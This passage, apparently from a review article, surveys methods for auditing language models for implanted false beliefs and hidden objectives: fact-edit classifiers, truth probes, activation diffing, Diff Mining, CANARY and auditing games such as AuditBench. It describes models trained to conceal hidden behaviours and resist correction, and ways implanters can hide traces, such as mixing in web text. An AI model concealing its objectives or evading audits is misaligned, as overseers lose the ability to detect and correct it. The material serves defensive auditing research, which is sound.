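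The researchers could separate edited facts from unedited ones only in activations from layers after the edited ones. An auditor could in principle check each layer in turn, starting from the earliest, to find the first where a suspicious group of facts separates from the rest. This would indicate where the model was edited rather than where the facts are stored. However, the auditor would need examples of edited facts, and anyone who had those would already know a good deal about the tampering.

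### From a list of facts to a search

An auditor will not normally have known edits in the suspect model to train on. The researchers therefore trained the classifier on edits to the original GPT-2 XL and GPT-J and tested it on edits to versions tuned to follow instructions. It worked about as well as before. For ROME edits to GPT-2 XL on zsRE, the F1 score was 95%.

They then also tested the classifiers on a different dataset from the one used in training. Scores for ROME stayed between 83% and 91%, and those for MEMIT between 70% and 77%. For MALMEN, a classifier trained on zsRE and tested on CounterFact scored only 25.9% in GPT-J and 6.8% in GPT-2 XL. So an auditor who knows the base model and the editing method can train a classifier on edits they make themselves. The study did not test classifiers on editing methods that were absent from their training data.

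A bigger obstacle is that the classifier judges one fact at a time, so somebody has to supply the candidates, and in a real audit nearly all of them will be unedited. The best result, for ROME edits to GPT-J, was a precision of 98.6% and a recall of 97.4%. The control's precision of about 50% implies that the test contained roughly equal numbers of edited and unedited facts, in which case the classifier wrongly flags about 1.4% of unedited facts. If an auditor checks 10,000 facts of which ten are edited, the classifier will flag nearly all ten, along with about 140 unedited ones. For MEMIT edits to GPT-2 XL, the same calculation gives seven correct flags and about 2,000 false ones.

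A list of 150 suspect facts is still useful because someone can look them all up, but a list of 2,000 is less useful. If the auditor has a reference work, comparing the model's answers with it would find the false ones without a classifier. *Has this Fact been Edited?* excludes edits made by finetuning and leaves to future work how to tell whether a model has been edited at all.

*STEAM* (2025) compares activations in a way that might reduce the dependence on labelled edits. For a model edited to give a new location for the Eiffel Tower, the researchers collect facts that the model already recalled correctly and whose answer is that same location. They then compare the edited fact's activations with those of the other facts, layer by layer. An auditor could similarly compare the claim that the Autonomous University of Madrid is in Sweden with facts the model recalls about universities that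 really are there, but would first need to suspect the claim.

### Four classes of false fact

Direct edits are the easier case. For beliefs implanted by training, the main evidence comes from Slocum and colleagues' study of "belief depth", meaning how far an implanted claim behaves like genuine knowledge. The study tests whether the claim generalizes, whether it holds up under challenge, and how the model represents it internally. The 24 false facts it uses fall into four classes according to how strongly each conflicts with what the model has already learned.

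| Class | Number of facts | Example of an implanted claim | What it contradicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egregious | 9 | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Basic science or history |
| Subtle | 5 | Roman concrete heals its own cracks by absorbing methane | Technical knowledge |
| Before the knowledge cutoff | 5 | Kansas voters removed abortion rights protections in August 2022 | News reports in the training data |
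| After the knowledge cutoff | 5 | President Trump abandoned his April 2025 tariff plan within days | Nothing the model has read |

The knowledge cutoff is the date at which a model's training data ends.

The researchers implanted each fact separately in Llama 3.3 70B by SDF, by AlphaEdit, and by a system prompt that asserts it. To test prompting fairly, they had another model write 20 persuasive prompts for each fact and kept the best.

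Prompting, like SDF, led the model to use the claims in loosely related tasks. The two methods produced different results when the researchers challenged the claims. They told the model "You were just finetuned on something false" and asked it to reason from first principles. They also asked it to find the error in a text that assumed the claim, and had a second model argue against the claim over four turns. Prompted models often abandoned the claims, whereas SDF models rarely did, except on some of the egregious facts.

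For example, Kansas voters rejected the amendment, but when the researchers warned the models about false training and asked for the result, the SDF model still answered that it had passed by 52% to 48%. The prompted model and the model edited with AlphaEdit both gave the correct result.

Letting Qwen3-32B reason for up to about 1,200 tokens also had a negligible effect on its implanted beliefs. The model switched positions partway through its reasoning in no more than about 10% of cases. Auditors therefore can't expect longer reasoning to make a model abandon a well-implanted belief.

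A claim's plausibility to the original model predicted these results fairly well. The probability the original model gave to the false option on multiple-choice questions accounted for around 60% of the variation between facts on most of the measures.

### What the standard probe finds

To test internal representations, Slocum and colleagues turned each multiple-choice question into two statements, one that agreed with the implanted claim and one that agreed with the fact it replaced. They counted an implant as successful only if the probe classified the false statement as true and the true statement as false.

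SDF made most implanted claims outside the egregious class look true to the probe. In a model trained on the Kansas story, the probe classifies the amendment's victory as true and its defeat as false. If the model still represents the old answer as true, it does so in a form this probe can't detect. So for most SDF beliefs, an auditor looking for a contradiction between the model's answers and its activations would find none.

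Prompting was about as effective as synthetic document finetuning (SDF) at making the standard probe classify false claims as true, although prompted models often abandoned the claims when challenged. A "true" reading can therefore reflect what the model is going along with in the current conversation. Instructing the model to scrutinise its beliefs while running the probe can help separate these claims from beliefs in the weights, because it lowered the readings for prompted claims more than for SDF claims. However, auditors are looking for beliefs in the weights, and the probe still tended to classify those as true.

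The format of the statements also affects the probe's results, so results from one format are weak evidence on their own. When the researchers wrote the statements as ordinary chat replies instead of multiple-choice answers, the results for implanted claims were more moderate. But the probe also classified many false replies from the original model as true, so it probably works less well on chat replies in general.

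Sutradhar and Roger reached a similar result with the Jacobian lens, which uses a fitted linear map to convert an activation from the middle of the model into the words it would make most likely at the output. They counted how many of the top ten words were terms for falsehood, such as "wrong", "mistaken" or their Chinese equivalents, just after Qwen3-8B had processed a claim in its prompt. Averaged over the middle layers, the count was 0.534 for false claims in the original model and 0.007 for true ones. For a model that had undergone SDF on the false claim, it was 0.006.

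The same SDF models still reacted to false claims that the researchers had implanted in other models, so the lens had not stopped working. The average was 0.324, a weaker signal than in the original model. The readings are less reliable as a guide to how firmly a model holds a particular claim. Sutradhar and Roger compared them with how often a model stuck to a claim from the prompt after two rebuttals. One trained model stuck less often to claims with more falsity words (a rank correlation of −0.37), but another showed no relationship.

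### A probe trained on other implants

Ordinary true and false statements might be the wrong data for training a probe to detect implanted beliefs. An implanted claim could resemble a true statement along the direction the standard probe uses but differ along another. Slocum and colleagues looked for such a direction with a method they call adversarial probing.

1. They implanted 20 false facts and 20 true ones in a single copy of Llama 3.1 8B, using SDF for both. The true facts went through the same process of invented documents.

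2. They added 20 subjects about which they had implanted nothing, making 60 in all.

3. They trained a probe on activations from layer 15 to separate true from false statements about 59 of the subjects.

4. They tested it on the one left out, and repeated this for each subject in turn.

The probe's training data therefore included many other implanted falsehoods, correctly labelled as false, but nothing about the one being tested. To do well, the probe had to rely on a feature common to implanted falsehoods.

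For most of the implanted claims, these probes found a single direction in the model's activations that separated the falsehood from genuine knowledge. They classified the egregious and subtle claims as false, even when the standard probe classified them as true after SDF. They found no such direction for any of the false claims about events after the knowledge cutoff, or for three of the five about earlier events.

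The true implants are an important control. If only false claims were implanted, a probe could succeed by detecting that a subject had appeared in synthetic documents or in recent training, which would not show whether the model treats the claim as false. Because the true implants share these clues, a probe can't use them to tell true implants from false ones.

Those clues are useful to an auditor, though, who would want to know about any claim that someone added later. The appendix reports that without the true implants, the probe caught more of the false claims about events before the cutoff, although two of the five still largely passed as true. All the claims about events after the cutoff still passed. Slocum and colleagues conclude that SDF leaves traces associated with synthetic data. A probe trained only to detect whether a claim was implanted might do better, since this one also had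 to distinguish true from false statements on the untouched subjects.

### What the stricter probe may be detecting

Slocum and colleagues warn that a detectable difference doesn't necessarily mean the model disbelieves the implanted claim. To see what their probe relied on, they broke its direction down with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that describes activations as combinations of many features, each tending to respond to a recognisable kind of text. Some of the features would be expected in a truth probe, such as one that responds to false statements about geography and history and another that responds to conspiracy theories and popular but unsupported ideas.

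The probe also associated implanted falsehoods with hypothetical scenarios, such as hitting a baseball pitched at 90% of the speed of light, and truth with whatever is normal, conventional or cautious. The researchers traced the second association to their own documents, which use words for surprise and unexpectedness far more often than ordinary web text does. This is apparently because a language model tends to describe a false discovery as unexpected when writing about it.

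If the probe partly detects a habit of style, an implanter can remove that clue by generating blander documents. Slocum and colleagues recommend roughly this to researchers who build models for auditing exercises. Their test may also have been easier than a real audit because, to save computation, they left out the ordinary web pages that normally help make an implanted belief less conspicuous.

The feature for conspiracy theories suggests that a probe could respond to widely discussed but untrue claims, and so flag an ordinary myth as readily as an implanted belief. The adversarial test doesn't rule this out because it doesn't include misconceptions that the model learned in pretraining.

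The researchers trained each probe on 19 other falsehoods they had implanted in the same model. An auditor has no such list, but could copy the suspect model, implant a few dozen harmless claims and train a probe on those. The classifiers for edited facts transferred between versions of a model, which is mildly encouraging. It is an open question whether a probe for SDF beliefs would transfer to claims that someone else implanted using different documents and a different method.

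### Why plausible beliefs are the hardest to find

These experiments suggest that the beliefs easiest to find in the activations are the ones that matter least. A ROME edit is easy to detect but shallow, and a model's belief in an egregious claim implanted by SDF tends to weaken under scrutiny, so neither would suit someone who wants to mislead users for a long time.

A false claim about a recent event is much more likely to pass for a learned belief. Suppose someone wants to implant the belief that a regulator cleared a certain drug, or that a politician withdrew from a race, shortly after the model's cutoff. The original model has no information either way, so the new belief doesn't conflict with an older one. A truth probe can only exploit knowledge that the model has, and here the model has none that would distinguish a false report from a true one. The probe's failure on such claims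 is therefore roughly what one should expect.

An auditor can still check the model's answers about recent events against outside sources. A model that gives confident answers about events after its stated cutoff has had some later training. But the check works only if the auditor asks about the right event.

The pattern is based on only five false claims about events before the cutoff, three of which the probe missed. One more or one fewer miss would change the proportion considerably. The stricter test also used an 8-billion-parameter model. Slocum and colleagues found that behavioural belief in six implanted facts stayed level or increased with size in models from 1 to 72 billion parameters, which gives no reason to expect the problem to become easier in larger models.

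### Reading how recently a model learned something

If truth is the wrong property for auditors to look for, a better one might be how recently the model acquired a belief. An implanter starts with a model that is already trained, so an implanted belief is newer than almost everything else in it.

Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) showed in *Fresh in memory* that a model's activations carry information about when it learned something. They finetuned Llama-3.2-1B on six datasets in a known order. The datasets contained questions and answers about 16,000 famous people, with every name replaced by a meaningless alias so that nothing from pretraining could reveal the order. They averaged the model's activations for each dataset. The six averages lay close to a straight line, in the order of training, when projected onto a suitable plane.

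A probe distinguished individual aliases in the first dataset from those in the last with more than 90% accuracy, including aliases it hadn't been trained on. It was less accurate at distinguishing aliases from adjacent datasets. With LoRA finetuning of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, accuracy was about 85%. The researchers balanced the data to check whether the probe was just detecting the model's confidence or the size of its activations, and neither fully explained the result.

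The signal is hard to erase completely. After 30 more rounds of training on all six datasets mixed together, which did nothing to reinforce their original order, the probe was still right about 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. That would be enough to show a tendency across many facts, but far too inaccurate to tell when the model learned any particular fact.

Slocum and colleagues added true implants as a control with this work in mind. An auditor would want to use the signal rather than control for it. In the study by Krasheninnikov and colleagues, the four earlier datasets also fell in the right order along the direction that separated the fifth from the sixth. They note that someone able to finetune a model might therefore recover information about the order of its pretraining data. An auditor could apply this by training a copy of the suspect model on two small datasets,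 one after the other, and using the direction between them to look for beliefs that are unexpectedly new. Krasheninnikov and colleagues left the idea for future work.

This recency signal may not help auditors find implanted beliefs. The aliases were new to the model, while most implanted claims concern things that appear often in its training data, such as cakes or Kansas. Retraining on an old dataset moved that dataset to the recent end of the line, and longer training pushed a dataset further in the same direction, so the signal reflects both how recently and how much the model was trained on the data. Legitimate updates and ordinary finetuning would look recent too, and someone who implanted a claim could make it look older by adding more ordinary training afterwards.

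### Effects on other beliefs

An auditor might also find tampering through its effect on things the implanter never meant to change. Sutradhar and Roger tested whether SDF damages a model's ability to tell real things from invented ones. They invented 24 things, including a mineral called orrenite and an Ondari River, and paired each with a real thing of the same type. They asked the model whether each item was real or fictional and measured how likely it was to answer "real".

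The original Qwen3-8B gave the invented things an average probability of 0.008 of being real. In models trained with SDF on a single false fact, the average was 0.343. Confidence in the real things hardly changed, and confidence in well-known fictions such as Hogwarts changed much less than confidence in the new inventions. Training on confident documents about something untrue seems to have made these models more likely to treat other unfamiliar things as real.

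This test uses output probabilities rather than activations, but unlike the probes and classifiers, it lets the auditor invent names instead of guessing what someone implanted. At most, it would show that something had happened to the model, not which claim was implanted. The effect may also be avoidable. Sutradhar and Roger trained one model to adopt facts from its prompt, using a mixture that included true facts and ordinary instructions, and it gave the invented things an average score of only 0.116. They compared all these models with an original they had available, and did not measure how much ordinary finetuning changes the score.

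## What a comparison with the original model reveals

An auditor who has the original model doesn't have to guess what normal weights and activations look like. Any difference in the suspect model comes from later training or editing. Model diffing is the study of what changed between two versions of a model.

For direct edits, subtracting the original model's weights reveals the edit site, and the difference also contains information about the subject. For ROME the difference is $\Lambda(C^{-1}k_*)^T$, so an auditor who can estimate $C$ can recover the direction of the key $k_*$. Sun and colleagues found that the sentence around a subject has little effect on its key. When they put the same subject into different templates, more than half of the model's attention stayed on the subject's tokens, and the vectors at the first edited layer were very similar. An auditor can therefore run the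 Autonomous University of Madrid and many other candidates through one generic sentence and check which candidate's key matches the recovered direction.

Training on invented documents changes many of a model's weight matrices, so researchers usually compare activations or outputs instead. One method trains a crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder that learns a shared set of features from both models, and looks for features that matter in only one of them. But *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) cautions that some apparent differences come from the crosscoder's own training, which favours shared features unless an exclusive one is active more often. In a toy model with known factors, exclusive features looked unusually active when the crosscoder had 1,024 features for 700 factors, but not when it had 4,096 features for 450 factors.

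### The Activation Difference Lens

The Activation Difference Lens (ADL) needs no such training. It comes from *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, by Minder and colleagues, and has three steps.

1. Average the difference. The researchers run both models on 10,000 samples of ordinary text and record the residual stream at the middle layer for each of the first five tokens. They subtract the original model's vector from the suspect model's and average over the samples:

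$$\bar\delta_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left(h_j^{\text{suspect}}(x_n) - h_j^{\text{original}}(x_n)\right)$$

Here $x_n$ is the $n$-th sample, $N$ is 10,000, and $j$ is the position of the token. The samples are unrelated, so effects that depend on a particular text mostly cancel out, leaving a shift that the finetuning added regardless of the text.

2. Translate the shift into words. The more successful of two techniques, Patchscope, uses a prompt that repeats unrelated words in a pattern ("man → man", "1135 → 1135", "hello → hello") and ends with a question mark. The researchers replace the vector at the question mark with a scaled copy of $\bar\delta_j$. The model tends to continue the pattern with words related to that vector.

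3. Add the shift back to steer the output. The researchers add a multiple of $\bar\delta_j$ at every token while the suspect model answers 20 ordinary requests. They use the largest multiple that still produces coherent text.

In a Gemma 3 model with 1 billion parameters that had learned the false cake-baking advice, the top Patchscope word was "Culinary", at 52% probability. The list also included "masterful" and the Korean words for "art" and "science". When the researchers steered this model and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it wrote a response headed "Science in a Glass: Cake Baking Method".

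### The test on 33 models

Minder and colleagues tested the method on 33 finetuned models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty were made by using SDF to implant each of five false stories separately in four models. Besides cake baking, the stories covered the Kansas referendum, Roman concrete, a unanimous committee vote for the drug Relyvrio, and a supposed habit among programmers of marking messy code "ignore below". Of the other 13 models, six were trained on harmful advice, six were trained to keep a word secret in a guessing game, and one was trained to express love for cats.

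The researchers gave the lists of words and the steered answers to an AI agent based on GPT-5 and asked it to work out the purpose of the finetuning. The agent could also send a few prompts to both models. Other agents had no ADL results but could send up to 50 prompts to both models. A second language model graded each agent's description from 1 to 5. The table shows the percentage of models whose average grade over five runs reached each level.

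| Agent | Prompts allowed | Broad topic (grade 2 or higher) | Specific details (grade 4 or higher) |
|---|---|---|---|
| With ADL | 0 | 82 | 24 |
| With ADL | 5 | 91 | 30 |
| Chat only | 50 | 39 | 1 |

The agent with ADL and five prompts did more than twice as well as the chat-only agents on the broad topic and about 30 times as well on details. The chat-only figure for details is close to zero, so a small change in it would change the second ratio a lot, but the gap is large. The chat-only agents also did best on the guessing-game models, whose replies openly reveal the game, so 39% probably overstates their success at finding false beliefs.

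However, a grade of 2 requires little precision. For a model trained on documents about why productivity rose at Mercedes, "business strategy" counts as the broad topic under the grading instructions. An auditor who learned only that would still have a lot to check.

### Finding the topic without the false claim

For the Gemma cake model, the agent concluded that the training was for technical culinary instruction, with scientific cooking terms and "thermal techniques". The grader gave this a 3, which requires the right topic and at least one key fact in general form. Stating any one of the cake story's seven key facts exactly would have been enough for a 4, so the agent had evidently not found that the model recommended 450°F or butter straight from the freezer.

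The method's design makes this outcome likely. Nearly every document in the training set is about baking, but each specific claim appears in only some of them, so a shift present on all text is more likely to represent baking than an oven temperature. An auditor also can't tell from words like "culinary" and "cake" whether the model's beliefs about cakes are false, because a model trained on accurate recipes might produce similar words.

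The topic is still a very useful lead, because an auditor can ask both models the same baking questions and look up any answer that changed. The agents had to describe the finetuning rather than look for false claims, so an auditor looking for changed facts might get further with the same five prompts.

Later researchers have tried to get more than single words out of the difference. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026), a paper on detecting backdoors, passes the difference through the original model's Jacobian lens. The resulting words reflect its effect later in the model rather than its direction at the middle layer.

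*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) used a model trained to describe an activation in ordinary sentences. Given the difference between the activations of a guessing-game model and its original, this describing model named the secret word for most of the guessing-game models. The most informative tokens came before the user's prompt, so the suspect model didn't have to generate any text. But none of the suspect models had an implanted false belief, and a secret word is simpler than a claim. For a false belief about baking temperature, an equally informative description would have to connect cakes with 450°F.

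### Why the trace appears

Minder and colleagues think the trace is a form of overfitting. If every training document is about cakes, the model can predict the documents slightly better by always representing "cake", even before anything relevant appears in the text. Nothing in the training penalises the model for doing this on other subjects.

They tested the explanation by removing the shift. While the finetuned model read a text, they replaced the part of its activation that lay along $\bar\delta$ with the corresponding part from the original model:

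$$\tilde h = P\,h^{\text{original}} + (I-P)\,h^{\text{suspect}}, \qquad P = \frac{\bar\delta\,\bar\delta^T}{\lVert\bar\delta\rVert^2}$$

$P$ keeps only the part of a vector that lies along $\bar\delta$, and $I-P$ keeps the rest. If the trace is overfitting, this replacement should make the model worse at predicting the synthetic documents and better at predicting ordinary text. The replacement made all three tested models worse on the documents. On ordinary text, the Qwen and Llama models improved and the Gemma model got slightly worse, but replacing unrelated directions had a similar effect on Gemma.

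This explanation implies that broad training should leave little trace, and the researchers found roughly that. They compared three models before and after chat training, which covers many subjects and tasks. The words and steered text were no more revealing than the baselines, except at one token position in one model. Three image-and-text models specialised in biomedicine, food and satellite images fell in between, with weak traces that sometimes let the agent describe the training.

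This is mostly good for auditors, because ordinary chat training would rarely cause a false alarm. But the method detects narrow training, so it could also flag a model trained on food for legitimate reasons.

### Mixing in ordinary text

If uniform data causes the trace, more varied data should weaken it. Minder and colleagues tested this with three of the false stories in three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters. They kept the number of synthetic documents at 40,000 and added increasing amounts of ordinary web text.

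Adding one web page for every ten synthetic documents reduced the trace considerably. With equal amounts of both, no agent averaged a grade above 2 in any setting. With two web pages for every document, steered text was about as unrelated to the training documents as baseline text, although some relevant words remained for Qwen3 1.7B.

The researchers also measured how this affected the strength of the implanted belief. Their score averages three tests: a choice between the true and false claims, an open question about the subject, and a comparison of full descriptions of the two worlds. In Llama 3.2 1B, the smallest amount of added text reduced the trace to the baseline but also weakened the belief. The other two models showed a similar but considerably milder trade-off.

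Slocum and colleagues already mixed synthetic and ordinary text in equal amounts, for a different reason. So someone implanting a belief could follow published advice and defeat ADL without having heard of it, at least in small models.

A more direct attempt to hide the trace worked less well. The researchers removed the five shift vectors from the model's activations throughout training, so the model couldn't use those directions. Much of the trace remained, and judging by the agent's grades, the removal helped in only one of three models. A comment on the original blog post, *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces*, suggests that mixing works better because, with unrelated text present from the first batch, a constant bias toward one topic is never the best solution for the model to learn.

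Mixing ordinary conversations into the training data had less effect on models trained on harmful advice. It reduced the trace, but agents with ADL still did better than the chat-only agents with 50 prompts. The models' harmful behaviour also persisted.

### Comparing outputs instead of activations

Even at the highest mixing ratio, some of the shift remained. Replacing the shift still harmed predictions of the synthetic documents about half as much as in the unmixed models. A more sensitive method might therefore find what ADL misses.

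*Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) compares the suspect model with the original without looking inside either. It uses logits, the scores a model gives to every possible next token before converting them to probabilities. Both models process the same ordinary web text. At each position, the method subtracts the original model's logits from the suspect model's and records the tokens with the largest increases, then counts how often each token was recorded. A slightly higher score for "cake" after an unrelated sentence would almost never change the model's reply, but the same small rise across thousands of sentences stands out in the counts.

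Diff Mining found more relevant words than ADL at every mixing ratio, up to two parts ordinary text to one part finetuning data. Agents given its words also received higher grades than agents given ADL's. Mixing therefore hides the topic from ADL but not from Diff Mining, and the better result didn't require activations. Most of the auditor's advantage here seems to come from having the original model.

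The method can also separate one subject from another. Kocher and colleagues applied it to a model with false beliefs about both cake baking and code comments, and grouped tokens that tended to rise together. One group contained "culinary", "bakery" and Chinese words for baking and cooking, while another was mainly about code. A third was almost entirely fragments in capital letters from the headings of the synthetic documents. These fragments are evidence of how the model was trained, but an implanter could remove them by formatting the documents differently. As with ADL, none of the top ten words in the baking group expressed a false claim.

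In a separate test on models with many implanted biases, a single pass found words related to about a third of the biases. The method needs the full set of logits, which an ordinary chat window doesn't show, and both models must split text into tokens the same way.

Auditors who can see only the models' replies have simpler options. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) compares two of them. In the first, a language model lists the differences between paired replies to the same 1,000 user prompts, and the pipeline groups and summarises them. The second passes the replies through another model with a sparse autoencoder and looks for features that appear more often in one model's replies. The two methods were about equally good at predicting differences in new replies, but the first usually described them in more useful terms. For example,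 it reported that one model "uses tables", while the second reported more pipe and hyphen characters.

This result shows that adding an interpretability tool to a comparison of replies doesn't necessarily improve the comparison. It doesn't show that simple baselines match ADL or Diff Mining, because both methods compared here work on replies.

Both methods detected that a model trained on risky financial advice gave harmful advice, even though it did so in only 3.4% of cases. Neither detected that another model had learned to assume its user was female, because the assumption never appeared in its replies to the 1,000 prompts.

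Kempf and colleagues didn't test implanted beliefs, but these would probably pose the same difficulty. An implanted belief that cakes should be baked at 450°F would show up only if one of the prompts led the model to mention the temperature. Kempf and colleagues warn that their methods are not ready to serve as a safety audit on their own.

### A score for contaminated training

An auditor may want an alarm rather than a list of words. Parekh (2026), in *CANARY*, proposes a score for whether finetuning data contained harmful examples. For each prompt, the method takes the difference between the two models' activations at the last token and passes it through a sparse autoencoder trained on the original model. It then removes features associated with writing style and measures what is left:

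$$S(x) = \lVert \text{Dec}(\text{mask}(\text{Enc}(\Delta h(x)))) \rVert^2$$

Here $\Delta h(x)$ is the activation difference for prompt $x$, Enc converts it into features, Dec converts features back, and the mask sets the style features to zero. The auditor averages the score over 10 to 30 prompts and compares the average with the score of a model that had only clean finetuning.

In Qwen2.5-0.5B, the score separated contaminated models from clean ones with an AUROC of 1.000, where 0.5 is chance, when 1% of the training examples contained harmful medical advice. A method that searched for harm in amplified outputs found nothing until contamination reached 7.5%. Parekh also included a control that most work on detecting implanted beliefs lacks, which was to finetune models on a harmless legal persona or on random tokens. The AUROC for these models was about 0.5, so the score was not just detecting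 finetuning.

The detailed results don't fully support the abstract's claim that the result at 1% contamination holds across four architectures. The comparison across architectures used 5% contamination, and SmolLM2-1.7B still reached only about 0.82. Finetuning with a very small LoRA correction lowered the Qwen model's score to between 0.82 and 0.86. Parekh argues that such a small correction also limits how much lasting harm an attacker can implant, but reports no measurement of that limit.

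Much of this may not carry over to implanted beliefs. The contaminated models had at most about 2 billion parameters. All of them had learned to give harmful medical advice, and the test prompts were also about medicine. A tendency to give harmful advice can affect replies to many medical questions, while a false belief about one drug may affect very few. An auditor who doesn't know the subject of the belief also can't choose prompts close to it.

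CANARY's activations also had no clear advantage over outputs in a second task, recognising individual harmful prompts. The activations and a standard measure of the difference between the two models' output probabilities both had an AUROC of 0.96.

### Whether this counts as localization

ADL identifies a direction in the activations, and removing that direction has a measurable effect, so it is localization in a broad sense. But the researchers chose the middle layer in advance. They could also read the trace at other layers, and relevant words were most common at the last one. The method therefore doesn't show which layer stores the belief or which weights were changed.

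The direction also doesn't seem to carry the belief. In Qwen3 1.7B and Gemma 3 1B, mixing in ordinary text removed most of the trace but weakened the false belief much less. If the direction carried the belief, the two should have declined together. The experiment that removed the direction measured only how well the model predicted text, so it doesn't show whether the model would have stopped recommending 450°F.

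Parekh comes closer to finding a control site. Setting a few of the autoencoder's features to zero in the contaminated Qwen model reduced its rate of harmful replies from 70% to 10% without making its text less fluent. But Parekh reports no comparison with zeroing the same number of randomly chosen features, and Wang and Veitch's experiments show why that comparison matters.

These results don't contradict Hase and colleagues, because none of these methods depends on knowing where the model stored the old fact.

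### When the original is missing

A related public model can sometimes replace the original. Minder and colleagues tested this with five false stories in two small models. They used the earlier pretrained version for comparison instead of the chat model that had been finetuned, so the difference also included all of the chat training. The trace became weaker, but the agent's grades did not change significantly. Someone who downloads a modified chat model could therefore compare it with the developer's published base model and still find a strong trace.

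However, these models were the easiest case because their training had no ordinary text mixed in. Nobody has shown that a substitute for the original model works when the trace is already faint. Chat training left almost no trace of its own, so it did little to obscure the implant. If another developer had given the model narrow training in medicine or law before the belief was implanted, both subjects could appear in the difference.

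Subtracting weights is much less forgiving, because a round of ordinary training between the substitute and the true original changes nearly every matrix.

The comparison model must also be free of the implant. If the model that the auditor takes to be the original already contains the belief, both versions share it and comparing them won't reveal it. Parekh acknowledges that CANARY can't be used when the clean version is unknown or in dispute.

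Auditors may be able to build a substitute for the original model. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) proposes training a harmless reference model to match the suspect model's activations, then looking for prompts on which the two still differ. The method is meant for behaviours that appear only under narrow conditions, such as a response to a secret trigger. The reference model doesn't learn the hidden behaviour, so the two models differ more on prompts related to it. The method might also reveal a belief about one obscure subject, but only if the auditor's prompts came close to that subject and the data used for matching did not.

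## Whether internal tools help an investigator who does not know what to look for

Comparing a suspect model with its original gives an auditor an advantage, but many auditors won't have the original. Some researchers think these auditors should simply question the model. They argue that a false belief does harm only through what the model says or does, so enough varied questions should eventually reveal it. They add that the auditor would have to question the model anyway to check any lead from an internal tool.

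The auditor might never ask about the right subject, and someone may have trained the model to hide what it has learned. To test how much these problems matter, researchers give investigators a tampered model without telling them what is wrong with it.

### A hidden objective based on an invented study

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues ran the best-known test of this kind, which they called an auditing game. One team implants a problem in a model, and other teams try to find it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes how the model, a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku, acquired its hidden objective.

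The model first trained on synthetic documents about an invented scientific paper attributed to a group at the University of Oxford. The paper is about reward models, which score a chatbot's replies during training so that the chatbot learns to give replies that score well. It lists 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share, such as a liking for recipes that include chocolate and a dislike of advice to see a doctor. Further training then taught the model to act on 47 of these preferences and to hide that it was doing so.

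The model's odd habits therefore come from false beliefs about reward models. To win, an investigator must find this explanation, not just notice that the model keeps adding chocolate to recipes.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four human teams found the hidden objective. But a team that has learned the answer can't play the game again, and four attempts are too few to compare tools. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, therefore built an AI agent that could play repeatedly.

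Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that the agent won the auditing game 13% of the time under realistic conditions. It tended to fixate on its early hypotheses. When the researchers ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. They had used the same game to develop the agent, so it might do worse on an unfamiliar model.

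Interpretability tools, which examine the inside of the model, and a tool for searching its training data were both important for winning. But the main interpretability tool, a sparse autoencoder, may have worked partly as another way to search the data. Fraser-Taliante and colleagues report that earlier agents could succeed with a sparse autoencoder trained on the same data as the suspect model, but failed with one trained on text that left out the documents about the Oxford study. A sparse autoencoder learns its features from the text it processes in training, so the successful one may have helped mainly by leading the agent to those documents.

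In one winning run that Anthropic published, the agent only prompted the model and searched its training data, without using tools that examine activations. Early on, the agent blamed a commercial bias. At turn 126 of 780, it found an invented Oxford study in the data, and it eventually counted more than 630 references to invented research. When the agent told the model that the studies were fake, the model rejected the correction. Slocum and colleagues found the same resistance in most of the beliefs they implanted with synthetic documents.

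Asking this model whether the study was genuine would therefore have misled an auditor. Searching a library catalogue for the study would have worked, but only if the auditor had already heard of it.

The winning report also contained a lot of noise. It listed 139 behaviours, although the invented paper describes only 52 preferences, and it concluded that someone had fabricated material across "virtually all areas of human knowledge". It treated the model's belief that the year was 2025 as a sign of confusion, although the model was probably right, since Anthropic published the work that year.

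An auditor who downloads a model of unknown origin will rarely have its training data, and so needs to know what an agent can find with the model alone.

### AuditBench

Anthropic had some success with questioning alone. Another of its agents, which holds hundreds of probing conversations in parallel, found seven of ten behaviours that researchers had implanted in test models, but a human had to review the many transcripts. AuditBench allows a much broader comparison between questioning and internal tools.

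Sheshadri and colleagues trained Llama 3.3 70B to play a fictitious assistant called PRISM-4 with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some, such as flattering the user, appear in many conversations. Others are narrower, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or giving only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic.

Each behaviour was implanted in two ways. With synthetic document finetuning (SDF), the model trained on 40,000 documents about fictional evaluations in which PRISM-4 showed the behaviour. With transcript distillation, it trained on 3,000 conversations that demonstrated the behaviour and 3,000 ordinary ones.

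The resulting models often confessed when asked directly, so the researchers also trained them to conceal the behaviour. They collected prompts that had produced confessions and had another model rewrite the replies to remove anything revealing. They then used supervised finetuning to train some models on the rewritten replies and on conversations that showed the hidden behaviour. Others were trained on the same kinds of material with KTO, which also treats the original confessions as examples of what to avoid. The KTO models confessed less often. Combining 14 behaviours, two ways of implanting them and two ways of concealing them produced 56 models.

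The investigator was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the suspect model and set its system prompt, and in most runs it had one additional tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to make ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and it succeeded if any was right. The researchers ran it 16 times on every model with each of 13 sets of tools.

With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best additional tool, "scaffolded text completion", raised the success rate to 58.0%. In text completion, the model is given raw text without chat formatting, so it may continue the text much as it would a training document. In the scaffolded version, an auxiliary model writes many varied openings, collects the continuations and passes them to the agent.

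Two other scaffolded tools did well. One has the suspect model write the user's next message instead of its own reply (53.2%), and the other starts the model's reply for it (51.6%). Without scaffolding, the same three techniques did no better than chat alone, so the advantage came from using them many times with good inputs.

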